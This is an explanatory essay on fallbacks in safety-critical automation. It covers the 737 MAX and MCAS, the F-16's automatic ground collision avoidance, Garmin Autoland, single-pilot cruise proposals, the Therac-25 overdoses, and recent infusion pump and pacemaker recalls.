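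Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. That is enough here because MCAS, unlike the aircraft as a whole, has a safe state. The software can stop, and the MAX can still fly normally. If the comparison fails, the limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer still lets a slow or confused crew control the aircraft.

A failed sensor can still set off a false stall warning and conflicting airspeeds, however. Congress addressed that separately.

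### What the law has required since

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 added requirements for safety assessments and human factors evaluations, including one that the FAA make manufacturers consider realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the first airliner certified under the full requirements was the largest MAX, the 737-10, which the FAA approved on 20 October 2026.

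In August 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) set common criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls. AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) explains that the rule applies to manufacturers seeking certification of a design. The NTSB had asked for more in 2019, when it wanted manufacturers to recheck their assumptions about pilots for aircraft already in service, and the FAA to develop proven methods for testing such assumptions and then require their use.

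A law passed in 2022 deals with the alarms. As FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out, every MAX must eventually have two additions:

- a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which gives the aircraft another source to check its two sensors against
- a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings.

The approval of the 737-10 triggered two deadlines. From October 2027, new MAX aircraft must have both features, and from October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air 610 crash, no MAX may fly without them.

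### The 2026 go-around fault

The FAA soon had to judge another assumption about MAX pilots. In September 2026, CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported that automated flight guidance could disengage during a go-around, when a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard* (Johnsson, 2026) traces the fault to two recent updates of the flight management computer. If a pilot changes the programmed route after a missed approach, the autopilot can switch from following the planned vertical path to a simpler way of controlling pitch.

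On 2 October an FAA review board decided that this fault was not a safety concern, because pilots keep full control and the indications are "clear and unambiguous". The FAA was again relying on the crew, but with better reason than it had with MCAS. The fault doesn't push the nose down or set off misleading alarms, and the display shows the pilots what has changed.

The main doubt is about timing, because the fault adds to the pilots' workload at a critical moment (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*). The missed approach was also when the Boeing 747 pilots in the simulator experiment had the most trouble holding their speed. Tests on crews who weren't expecting the disconnection would better support the FAA's judgement. Boeing has given airlines a procedure to use while it develops a permanent software fix.

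## Automatic landing and collision avoidance as backups for pilots

Airbus and Boeing relied on pilots to cope when the automation went wrong. Software can also back up the pilot. Some fighter jets pull out of a dive by themselves if the pilot has passed out, and some small aircraft can land themselves.

### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain so much blood from the brain that the pilot loses consciousness, and a pilot in cloud can lose track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. A blackout lasts about 12 seconds on average, and the pilot needs another 15 seconds to recover, according to The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025).

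The Air Force first tried to prevent crashes with warnings. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* why these often failed. The warnings had to sound early enough for pilots to react, so they often sounded when nothing was wrong, and pilots learned to ignore them. Other pilots missed the warnings because they were unconscious, disoriented or too busy. Extra training didn't prevent the crashes either.

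The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, doesn't need the pilot to react. It repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to escape now, by rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
2. It uses GPS to find the aircraft's position on a stored terrain map, then scans a fan-shaped area ahead. The fan bends into a turn. In a steep dive the system scans in every direction, because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any of them.
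3. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a simple profile of the ground.
4. If the escape path touches that profile anywhere, the flight control computer takes over, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.
5. Once the aircraft is clear, the pilot gets control back.

Because the system predicts the escape maneuver and not just the current course, it can wait to act until just before escape becomes impossible. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots needs about 1,600 feet of height for a 5 g pull-up, ignoring the time needed to roll level. In the stall experiment, surprised pilots took about four seconds to begin responding. The F-16 would fall another 2,400 feet in that time, so a warning for the pilot would have to sound at about 4,000 feet. A pilot who planned to pull up at 3,000 feet would get a false alarm on every dive,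 while the automatic system would not intervene.

### Why preventing a crash comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere. It must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If preventing a collision might break one of the first two rules, the system stays inactive. This order makes sense because the crashes it would prevent are very rare. If about 600 F-16s each fly 300 hours a year, 12 saves in 12 years is one save per 180,000 flight hours. A system that wrongly took over once in 1,000 hours would do so 180 times for every save, sometimes in combat or close to another aircraft. Pilots would probably switch it off and lose its protection. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding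 nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft.

The first rule also affects how the system handles bad data. The part that moves the controls runs on the F-16's redundant flight control computers, but the map and navigation equipment may have no backup. The flight control computers therefore monitor the rest of the system and block a recovery if something seems wrong. The FAA VAIL Project explains that such a system switches itself off if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude. The original MCAS, by contrast, acted on a single unchecked sensor. Switching off is safe in that it leaves the pilot no worse off than in an F-16 without Auto GCAS, though an unconscious pilot would still crash.

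Engineers tested the system by diving a research aircraft at real mountains. They measured the safety margin as the number of seconds the recovery could have been delayed before it was too late. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes test runs that began with a margin of at least four seconds and worked down to 1.5. An earlier version of the system had already saved the research aircraft in 1995.

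According to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, the final test programme made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the same statistics as before, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. HSE allows at most 1 in 100 for a person. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because the engineers chose the dives and real emergencies may be less orderly.

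### How many pilots it has saved

Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, who was announcing that Israel would install the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The number may be several years old, because The Aviationist gives the same F-16 count for 2022, along with three F-22s, which use a different system.

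The most convincing saves involve unconscious pilots, who could not have recovered on their own. Popular Science reports that two pilots passed out over Nevada about six months apart, and the system took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. In another case, a student pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder. It is less certain that pilots who were awake would have crashed without the system, although very little time is left by the time it acts. The number of saves is also not a success rate, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

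The US Navy and Marine Corps are now following the Air Force on automatic ground collision avoidance. The Marines' version for older F/A-18s warns the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot does not respond. Test crews devoted 16 of their 64 flights to looking for false activations. According to Navy budget documents quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), such a system "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps" over two decades.

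### Garmin Autoland

Auto GCAS needs to fly the aircraft for only a few seconds. Autoland, which the American avionics company Garmin introduced in 2019, lands small aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated and may never recover. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on distance, fuel, weather, terrain, wind and runway length. Then it flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands and brakes to a stop. The pilot can cancel it and take over by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

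Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. Two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, without passengers from Aspen to an airport near Denver. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the aircraft automatically began an emergency descent, according to Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025). The operator's chief executive said Autoland then activated by itself because the air in the cabin had become too thin (FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*).

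Both pilots were conscious, although the aircraft's automated messages reported that the pilot was incapacitated. They could have cancelled Autoland but let it land the aircraft. The operator called this "conservative judgment" and said that the pilots monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned (King Air Magazine).

This was probably a sensible choice. Lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement before the pilot notices, so a crew that has just lost cabin pressure has some reason to distrust its own judgement, even if everything seems fine. If Autoland had made a mistake, the pilots could still have taken over.

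The cabin pressure seems to have triggered the system, though it is only an indirect sign that the pilots are in trouble. The system was wrong about the pilots, but in this case the error did little harm beyond misinforming controllers about the crew's condition. The landing shows that the system can work outside tests, but not how reliably.

### What makes these jobs suitable for a machine

Both systems have narrow tasks and fairly simple triggers. Auto GCAS performs one manoeuvre. Autoland chooses an airport and lands the aircraft, and autopilots on larger aircraft have handled the landing part for decades. Auto GCAS can use geometry to determine whether an escape path crosses a mountain, and the button a passenger presses to start Autoland is even easier to interpret.

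Intervening also adds little risk. Auto GCAS takes over when the aircraft would probably otherwise crash within seconds, and a false activation usually just makes the aircraft climb. A false activation of MCAS was much more dangerous because it pushed the nose down. The alternative to Autoland is usually a passenger who can't fly, so even a rough landing would be an improvement.

Another advantage is that the human and the machine tend to fail for different reasons. A pilot's blackout doesn't affect the GPS or the terrain map. The ice on Air France 447, by contrast, affected both the autopilot and the pilots.

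### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed using automation to let one airline pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). European rules currently require two pilots on every jet airliner. One may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, but an eMCO shift would last about two and a half hours, and the resting pilot would leave the cockpit. A later step could be to have only one pilot for the whole flight.

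The manufacturers argue that modern airliners already need little from the crew in cruise. They propose adding a system that detects when the pilot is incapacitated, wakes the other pilot and keeps the aircraft stable in the meantime. The aircraft would also avoid other traffic and descend automatically if the cabin lost pressure. The manufacturers want to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, where airlines carry extra crew so that pilots can take turns resting.

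EASA commissioned a study on whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as having two in the cockpit. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on a survey of European pilots and on experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, and concluded that equivalent safety can't currently be demonstrated.

Pilot incapacitation can be hard to detect. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a human at this. Eye trackers may not work reliably in all light or with sunglasses, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies. Pilots also make few control inputs during a long cruise, which leaves software little to assess. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but even if they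 always spotted the problem, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

The lone pilot may also fall asleep. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

Grogginess can impair the second pilot's thinking for up to 35 minutes after waking. Even so, crews in the experiment handled an engine fire as well as usual when the second pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. But few crews took part, and that pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started. A sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet would be harder to handle, because the sleeping pilot would have only about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask before becoming unable to act usefully.

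The third main problem is the loss of cross-checking. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion after a passenger fell ill, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no substitute for a second pilot who can question a decision. A more mundane problem is that healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours.

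These findings don't prove that eMCO would be more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their new systems, so they couldn't assess how well the systems would work. More opportunities to sleep might also leave pilots better rested for landing, but the study couldn't determine whether this was true. However, the manufacturers are asking to change an arrangement that already works very well, so it seems fair to expect them to supply the evidence.

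Replacing an airliner's second pilot is a much harder standard for automation to meet than emergency autoland, which only has to do better than having no pilot. The automation would have to replace a trained person who is awake, watching and already in the next seat. The captain of Air France 447 had left two pilots in the cockpit while he rested, and he came back too late to prevent the stall.

Pilots' unions oppose the proposal. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them in Europe, argues that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. After the study appeared, the association's technical director called the push for eMCO "commercially driven" and said that new technology should complement a crew of two, according to African Pilot's *Single Pilot Concept Stalls on Safety Grounds for Now*. The unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, but the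 study supports the unions' main safety objections. According to the study, the financial benefit would also be small unless regulators lengthen the hours that pilots may work, presumably because the longest flights would otherwise still need extra crew.

As of 2026, EASA isn't moving towards approving extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Its rulemaking now focuses on "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot crews, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload. EASA says it would reconsider smaller crews only after these systems had proved their safety benefit on normal two-pilot flights. On those flights, if the monitor misses an incapacitated pilot, the other pilot can still notice.

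## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and its missing safety locks

A radiotherapy machine has an easier fallback than an airliner, because it can switch off its beam and stop. The Therac-25 nevertheless gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, had installed eleven of these computer-controlled machines in the United States and Canada. There was no official investigation, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

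### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow, dangerous beam. For shallow tumours, it treated the patient with the electrons directly, using magnets to spread the beam over a wider area and make it safe. For deeper tumours, the electrons struck a target that produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out their intensity. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment.

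A turntable carried the equipment for both modes and rotated the right set into the beam's path. In a third position, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would land, with the beam off. If the machine produced its X-ray current while the turntable was in any position except the X-ray one, the patient would receive a huge dose.

The previous model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which block a dangerous action until the conditions for it are met. Separate circuits monitored how the electron beam was spread and kept the beam off if something was wrong. The computer was added for convenience, and the machine could work without it. On the Therac-25, AECL moved many of these safety checks into software and didn't duplicate them in hardware. One programmer had written that software over several years, starting from the code of an older model.

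### The six overdoses

A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it. The Therac-25 overdoses were far larger but hit small areas of the body.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
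| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Needed skin grafts; minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysed; died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
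| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Already had terminal cancer; died in April of complications from the overdose |

These figures are rough. When clinics recreated the faults, the dose varied enormously between machines. Investigators traced the two Tyler accidents to one software bug and the second Yakima accident to another, but never established what caused the first three accidents.

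### Editing too quickly

In Tyler, the same operator treated both men. Each time she typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The bug worked like this:

1. When she first reached the bottom of the screen, the program took the data as complete. It chose beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. She moved the cursor up, corrected the mode and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds were over.
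3. The program should have looked for edits throughout this time. But it cleared the flag that triggered the check after the first of several delays, so it missed her correction.
4. Another part of the program, running at the same time, did read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.

The machine's beam was now set for one mode and its turntable for the other, and the software did not check that they matched. The screen displayed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready".

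The bug appeared only when someone edited the treatment data quickly, so experienced operators were the most likely to trigger it. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler accident and couldn't reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised with the operator until he could trigger it at will. AECL reproduced it only after he explained how fast the typing had to be. The company had told users that it had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when questioned, it said this meant 2,700 hours of use.

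The Therac-20 had the same bug. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. After hearing about the accidents at Tyler, he found that the students' unusual editing was triggering the bug and that the machine's protective circuits were keeping the beam off. This is close to a controlled experiment on the interlocks, since the bug that only blew fuses on the Therac-20 was lethal on the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits.

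### A counter that returned to zero

In the second Yakima accident, the operator used the mirror and lamp to position a patient, then gave the "set" command to rotate the turntable back for an X-ray treatment.

While the machine was getting ready, the program repeatedly ran a setup routine that added 1 to a variable. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it went from 255 back to 0 and the program skipped the check.

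The operator gave the command at exactly that moment, so the software skipped the check and turned on the full beam with the mirror still in its path. The patient should have received 86 rads in total. AECL corrected the bug by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding 1.

### What the operator could know

When the Therac-25 detected a fault, it either "suspended" the treatment, which required a full reset, or "paused" it. After a pause, the operator could press P for "proceed", up to five times.

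At the first Tyler accident, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". The manual didn't explain the code. A sheet attached to the machine called it a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. According to *Medical Devices*, an account based on Leveson and Turner's investigation, these messages were meant only for AECL's internal use during development.

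The display falsely indicated an underdose, showing 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested. The radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, which then gave a low reading. The operator pressed P, and the beam came on again.

After the first dose, the patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator was outside the shielded room. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door.

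The operator's decision to proceed was reasonable given her experience and training. The machine stopped often, and until then the stops had only caused inconvenience. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator testified that she was taught in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

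If each of the eleven machines had stopped harmlessly ten times a day for 250 days a year, there would have been about 45,000 harmless stops and six overdoses over the 20 months of the accidents. An operator who treated every stop as harmless would have been wrong about once in 7,500 stops. The stop rate is invented, but the example shows how quickly false alarms can train people to carry on, as the early ground warnings did with fighter pilots.

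A more suspicious operator could have prevented only the second dose in Tyler, because the first took less than a second. Caution might have helped more in Hamilton, where the operator pressed P four times while the display read "no dose".

### "Impossible" overdoses

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in 1983, but it counted only hardware faults in the computer and left out software errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, and justified neither number.

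After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty turntable switch, though it couldn't reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet it told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely, because the accident resembled the later one in Yakima.

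The claim that the modification had made the machine safer also did harm. Three months after the modification, the first Yakima patient developed striped burns, and the hospital's staff looked for other explanations. They even X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires didn't match the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, with such an improvement in safety, the staff hadn't believed the machine could have malfunctioned.

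When the hospital asked AECL, the company sent two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton and the Marietta patient had already sued. After the first Tyler accident, an AECL engineer again said that the machine could not overdose a patient. According to Hager, the company also said it knew of no other cases. The Tyler hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and it overdosed a second patient there four days later.

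The staff at these hospitals were also a fallback, since they could have stopped using the machine. AECL's assurances made them less likely to do so. Each hospital thought its case was the only one, so nobody outside the company could see the pattern.

### The fixes

AECL first responded to the editing bug with a letter telling hospitals to pull the cap off the "cursor up" key and tape over the switch. The FDA objected that the letter didn't describe the defect or its dangers. In May 1986 the agency declared the machine defective and asked for a full plan of corrections. The second Yakima accident happened while the FDA and AECL were still negotiating the plan. In February 1987 American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and the advice remained in effect until August.

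The final plan corrected both bugs, replaced the cryptic codes with meaningful messages and required operators to re-enter everything after a dose-related stop. It also added protection in hardware:

- A circuit shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, without relying on the software. Previously, the software had needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds.
- A separate sensor measured the position of the turntable.
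- An interlock allowed X-ray mode only if the target and filter were in place.

A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended the turntable sensor in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock two months later. AECL didn't install one. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment, but AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could continue after a malfunction, from five to three.

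The sensor would probably have prevented the second Yakima overdose, where the turntable was in the wrong place. It might not have been enough in Tyler, where the turntable matched the corrected prescription but the beam settings didn't. The single-pulse circuit protects against more kinds of failure because it measures the radiation itself.

### Always another bug

Leveson and Turner argue that fixing individual bugs is not how to make a system safe, because "there is always another software bug". After each accident, AECL looked for a separate fault to repair, first in a switch and then in the editing code. The Yakima accident involved a different error, in a counter elsewhere in the program. The FDA then learned of more problems, including editing keys that could start the beam. Designers should therefore assume that the software contains errors and make sure that no single error can kill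 someone.

The FDA's Ed Miller came to a similar conclusion about the repaired machine. He could not say that every dangerous software error was gone, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

This argument is very convincing for the Therac-25, where the hazard was easy to measure and stopping was safe. It is harder to apply where software can cause harm without crossing any obvious physical limit. Users also complained that the Therac-25 sometimes delivered 10 to 30% too little radiation, which a circuit that detects huge pulses would not detect.

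Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, looked back after 30 years and found limited progress. Records of what software did before an accident had become common, although their volume made warning signs hard to find. But engineers were still replacing hardware protection with software and assuming that code from an old product would be safe in a new one. Investigators still blamed operators for mistakes that confusing designs had caused. She had praised the FDA's original response but judged its later follow-through weak.

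Leveson also wrote that in every software-related accident she had studied, someone had used a calculated probability to persuade decision makers that the accident couldn't happen. Studying only accidents can't show how often such calculations are right. IEC 62304 addresses part of her complaint by requiring manufacturers to assume that software will fail.

### An infusion pump in 2025 and 2026

A recent series of recalls of the Ivenix infusion pump, which delivers drugs and fluids to patients, also involved software faults. In January 2025 the pump's manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi, began warning hospitals about two faults, according to FDA's *Update on Alert*. The pump could stop working if staff silenced an alarm 70 times. And if they started a second infusion just as the first one finished, the pump could later restart the first and deliver too much. Like the Therac-25 bugs, these faults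 required an unusual count or precise timing, so ordinary testing could easily miss them.

An update corrected both faults, but that November the company reported two more. The pump could estimate its remaining battery charge incorrectly and shut down without the usual warnings, and typing a rate with two leading zeros could freeze its screen. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* mentions two serious injuries and lists another update, version 5.10.2, as the remedy.

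That version introduced a new battery fault. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, the pump can wrongly report its battery health, typically as 69%, then sound an alarm and shut down within five minutes unless someone plugs it in. The FDA put this recall in its most serious class, although the company knew of no serious injuries or deaths when it wrote to hospitals on 30 April 2026. Staff were to keep the pumps plugged in until a further update, which the company expected in July, and a nurse was to accompany any patient who needed a critical infusion while being moved.

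Communication was much better than in the 1980s. Fresenius Kabi described the fault to every affected customer before anyone was known to have been seriously hurt, whereas Therac-25 users learned most of what they knew from one another. The alarm also shows staff what is wrong and gives them time to act. But a repair for one battery fault had led to another, and patients again depended on staff as a temporary safeguard.

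The Therac-25's hardware remedy worked by stopping the machine, so it would not solve the problem of a drug pump that shuts down because its software misjudges the battery. Stopping a pump can prevent an overdose, but it may also harm a critically ill patient. A closer equivalent would be an independent measurement of the battery, so that a single wrong estimate by the software couldn't shut the pump down.

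## Pacemakers and insulin pumps that must keep working after a fault

People who use a pacemaker or an automated insulin pump would soon be in danger without it, so each device has a simpler backup mode for faults instead of just switching off. A pacemaker's backup has to work unaided because the wearer can't see or adjust what the device is doing. An insulin pump sounds an alarm, and the wearer then has to act.

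### How a battery fault starts Safety Mode

A pacemaker sits under the skin of the chest and connects to the heart through wires called leads. It detects the heart's own beats and sends an electrical pulse when a beat doesn't come in time. Some people need a pulse only occasionally. Others are pacemaker-dependent, meaning their hearts would beat dangerously slowly or stop without the device.

The American company Boston Scientific makes the Accolade family of pacemakers. About 1.4 million were in use in 2025, according to Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025). If the computer in one of them keeps resetting, the pacemaker enters Safety Mode, which paces the heart with fixed settings that no doctor can change. Boston Scientific (2024) explained how a battery defect can trigger it:

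1. Some factory workers processed part of the battery in a way that left too much lithium salt. Late in the battery's life, this can raise its internal resistance.
2. The pacemaker draws extra current when it communicates by radio with a clinic's equipment or a monitor in the patient's home. The battery delivers its resting voltage minus the current times the internal resistance, so the voltage dips.
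3. If the voltage falls below a minimum, the computer resets, which interrupts the radio session.
4. After three resets within 48 hours, the pacemaker enters Safety Mode.

The change is permanent, as FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* points out, so the patient needs an operation to replace the pacemaker.

About 70% of these events happened while clinic staff were checking the device. The voltage dips were brief, so in most cases the normal pacing program could probably have kept running if the radio had stayed off. Three resets in two days are generally a reasonable sign of serious trouble, but here the failover replaced settings a doctor had chosen for the patient with ones that could be much worse.

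### Why the backup can stop pacing

Safety Mode paces the lower chambers of the heart 72.5 times a minute, but it withholds a pulse whenever it detects what looks like a natural beat. It can respond to signals as small as 0.25 millivolts. The usual minimum for the lower chambers is 2 to 3 millivolts, according to *Daily Measurements from Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices to Assess Health Status*, so Safety Mode is roughly ten times as sensitive.

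Safety Mode also senses electrical signals over a much wider area. Pacemakers often measure the voltage between two electrodes close together at the end of a lead, but Safety Mode measures it between the tip of the lead and the pacemaker's metal case. In *A Fortuitous Syncope*, a case report about implanted defibrillators, Salukhe, Wright and colleagues (2008) put that distance at 100 to 150 millimetres, compared with about 8 millimetres between the two closer electrodes.

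The pacemaker's case lies next to the chest muscles, which produce electrical signals when the patient lifts or pushes something. Safety Mode can count those signals as heartbeats and withhold pacing pulses. A patient whose heart still beats adequately may not notice, but a pacemaker-dependent patient may have no heartbeat until the muscles relax.

The settings have some justification. High sensitivity makes the pacemaker less likely to miss a weak natural beat and fire a pulse at a bad moment, which can occasionally trigger a dangerous rhythm. Measuring from the case presumably helps if one of the wires in a lead has broken. Safety Mode also defends against electrical noise by pacing at a fixed rate regardless of what it detects, but muscle signals evidently don't always activate this defence.

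Safety Mode also uses strong 5-volt pulses, which drain the already faulty battery faster. A pacemaker normally has three months of power in reserve once it needs replacing, but Boston Scientific warned that a device in Safety Mode might not last that long.

### How often the backup fails

Caughron, Dhruva and Raitt (2025) studied American veterans whose pacemakers had entered Safety Mode. Among those at risk from its settings, 52% had major complications, which ranged from nearly fainting to death, according to Boston Scientific. The backup therefore failed about half of the patients who most needed it, a much higher rate than the 1 in 10 that HSE assumes for a human operator.

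Other manufacturers' backup modes seem to have fewer serious problems. In *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's database of reported problems from 2021 to 2024. They found 574 major events involving backup modes: 525 in Safety Mode, 31 in Abbott's version, 18 in Medtronic's and none in Biotronik's.

Those counts can't be read as failure rates, because the battery defect pushed many Boston Scientific pacemakers into their backup mode and the database doesn't record how many devices entered each mode without incident. The details of individual events are more informative. In a conference abstract covering a longer period, Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025) counted 354 reports of fainting in Safety Mode, 204 of which described withheld pulses or false detection. None of the 71 fainting reports for Abbott and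 Medtronic did. If even a tenth of the cases at those two companies had involved withheld pulses, the chance of finding none in 71 would be less than 1 in 1,000.

Doctors who had read the warnings about Safety Mode were probably more likely to look for this explanation and report it, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole difference.

The hazard was also known before the Accolade recalls. Boston Scientific's older Ingenio family had the same backup settings and a similar battery problem. In June 2021, Boston Scientific (2021) reported 65 cases of Ingenio devices entering Safety Mode and named muscle signals as a cause of withheld pacing. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Update to 2021 Advisory Regarding Certain Boston Scientific Pacemakers* (2023) reported a total of three deaths and 15 reports of pauses during checks. Some pauses lasted about 20 seconds, or 24 missed beats at Safety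 Mode's rate.

### Recalls and repairs from 2024 to 2026

The first Accolade recall covered about 13% of the pacemaker family, all built before September 2018. The FDA and the company later extended it as more devices proved to be at risk.

| Date | Devices covered | Harm reported | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Dual-chamber and resynchronisation models built before September 2018 | 2 deaths, 832 injuries | Replace the device in high-risk patients once four years or less of battery life remain |
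| August to October 2025 | More than 1 million devices | No further deaths | Install the first software update |
| March to May 2026 | Every model upgraded, with closer follow-up for those with the larger battery | 4 deaths, 2,557 serious injuries | Install the second update, and don't replace a device before confirming the battery fault |

The latest figures, from the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, run to 18 March 2026. Many of the injuries are probably early replacement operations, which Boston Scientific describes as the most common outcome. All three recalls are in the FDA's most serious class.

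The risk to any one patient is still small. By September 2025, the company had counted 1,360 Safety Mode events caused by the battery among 1.8 million devices sold. But the risk comes late in the battery's life. Among the resynchronisation pacemakers in the first recall, which coordinate both sides of the heart and use the larger battery, 3.27% had entered Safety Mode by just under ten years.

Neither the FDA nor the company recommended replacing every device, because an operation carries its own risks and most patients would not have benefited from it.

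The first software update added a daily battery test. The pacemaker switches on its radio for a few milliseconds and measures the battery's resistance. If the resistance is rising, the device alerts the clinic. If it rises further, the device switches off its longer-range radio so that the voltage can't dip far enough to cause resets.

The update left some automatic radio activity running, which could still trigger Safety Mode. A magnet near the pacemaker could also make a healthy battery fail the test, which switched off the radio unnecessarily. The second update corrected both faults, according to Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026).

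Switching off the radio protects the pacing but ends remote monitoring. FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) explained that only a clinic visit or remote monitoring can reveal that a device is in Safety Mode. With the second update, a remotely monitored patient whose radio has switched off appears on the clinic's list of unmonitored patients after 14 days, but the clinic gets no specific alert, so staff have to notice the name and find out why it is there.

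The company also expects 7.6% of the pacemakers with larger batteries to need replacing early because the repair's test has switched off their radio. On average, those devices lose about 11% of their expected life. The FDA warns that the earlier alert may be too sensitive, which could lead to unnecessary operations. Clinic equipment held against the chest can still push certain devices into Safety Mode.

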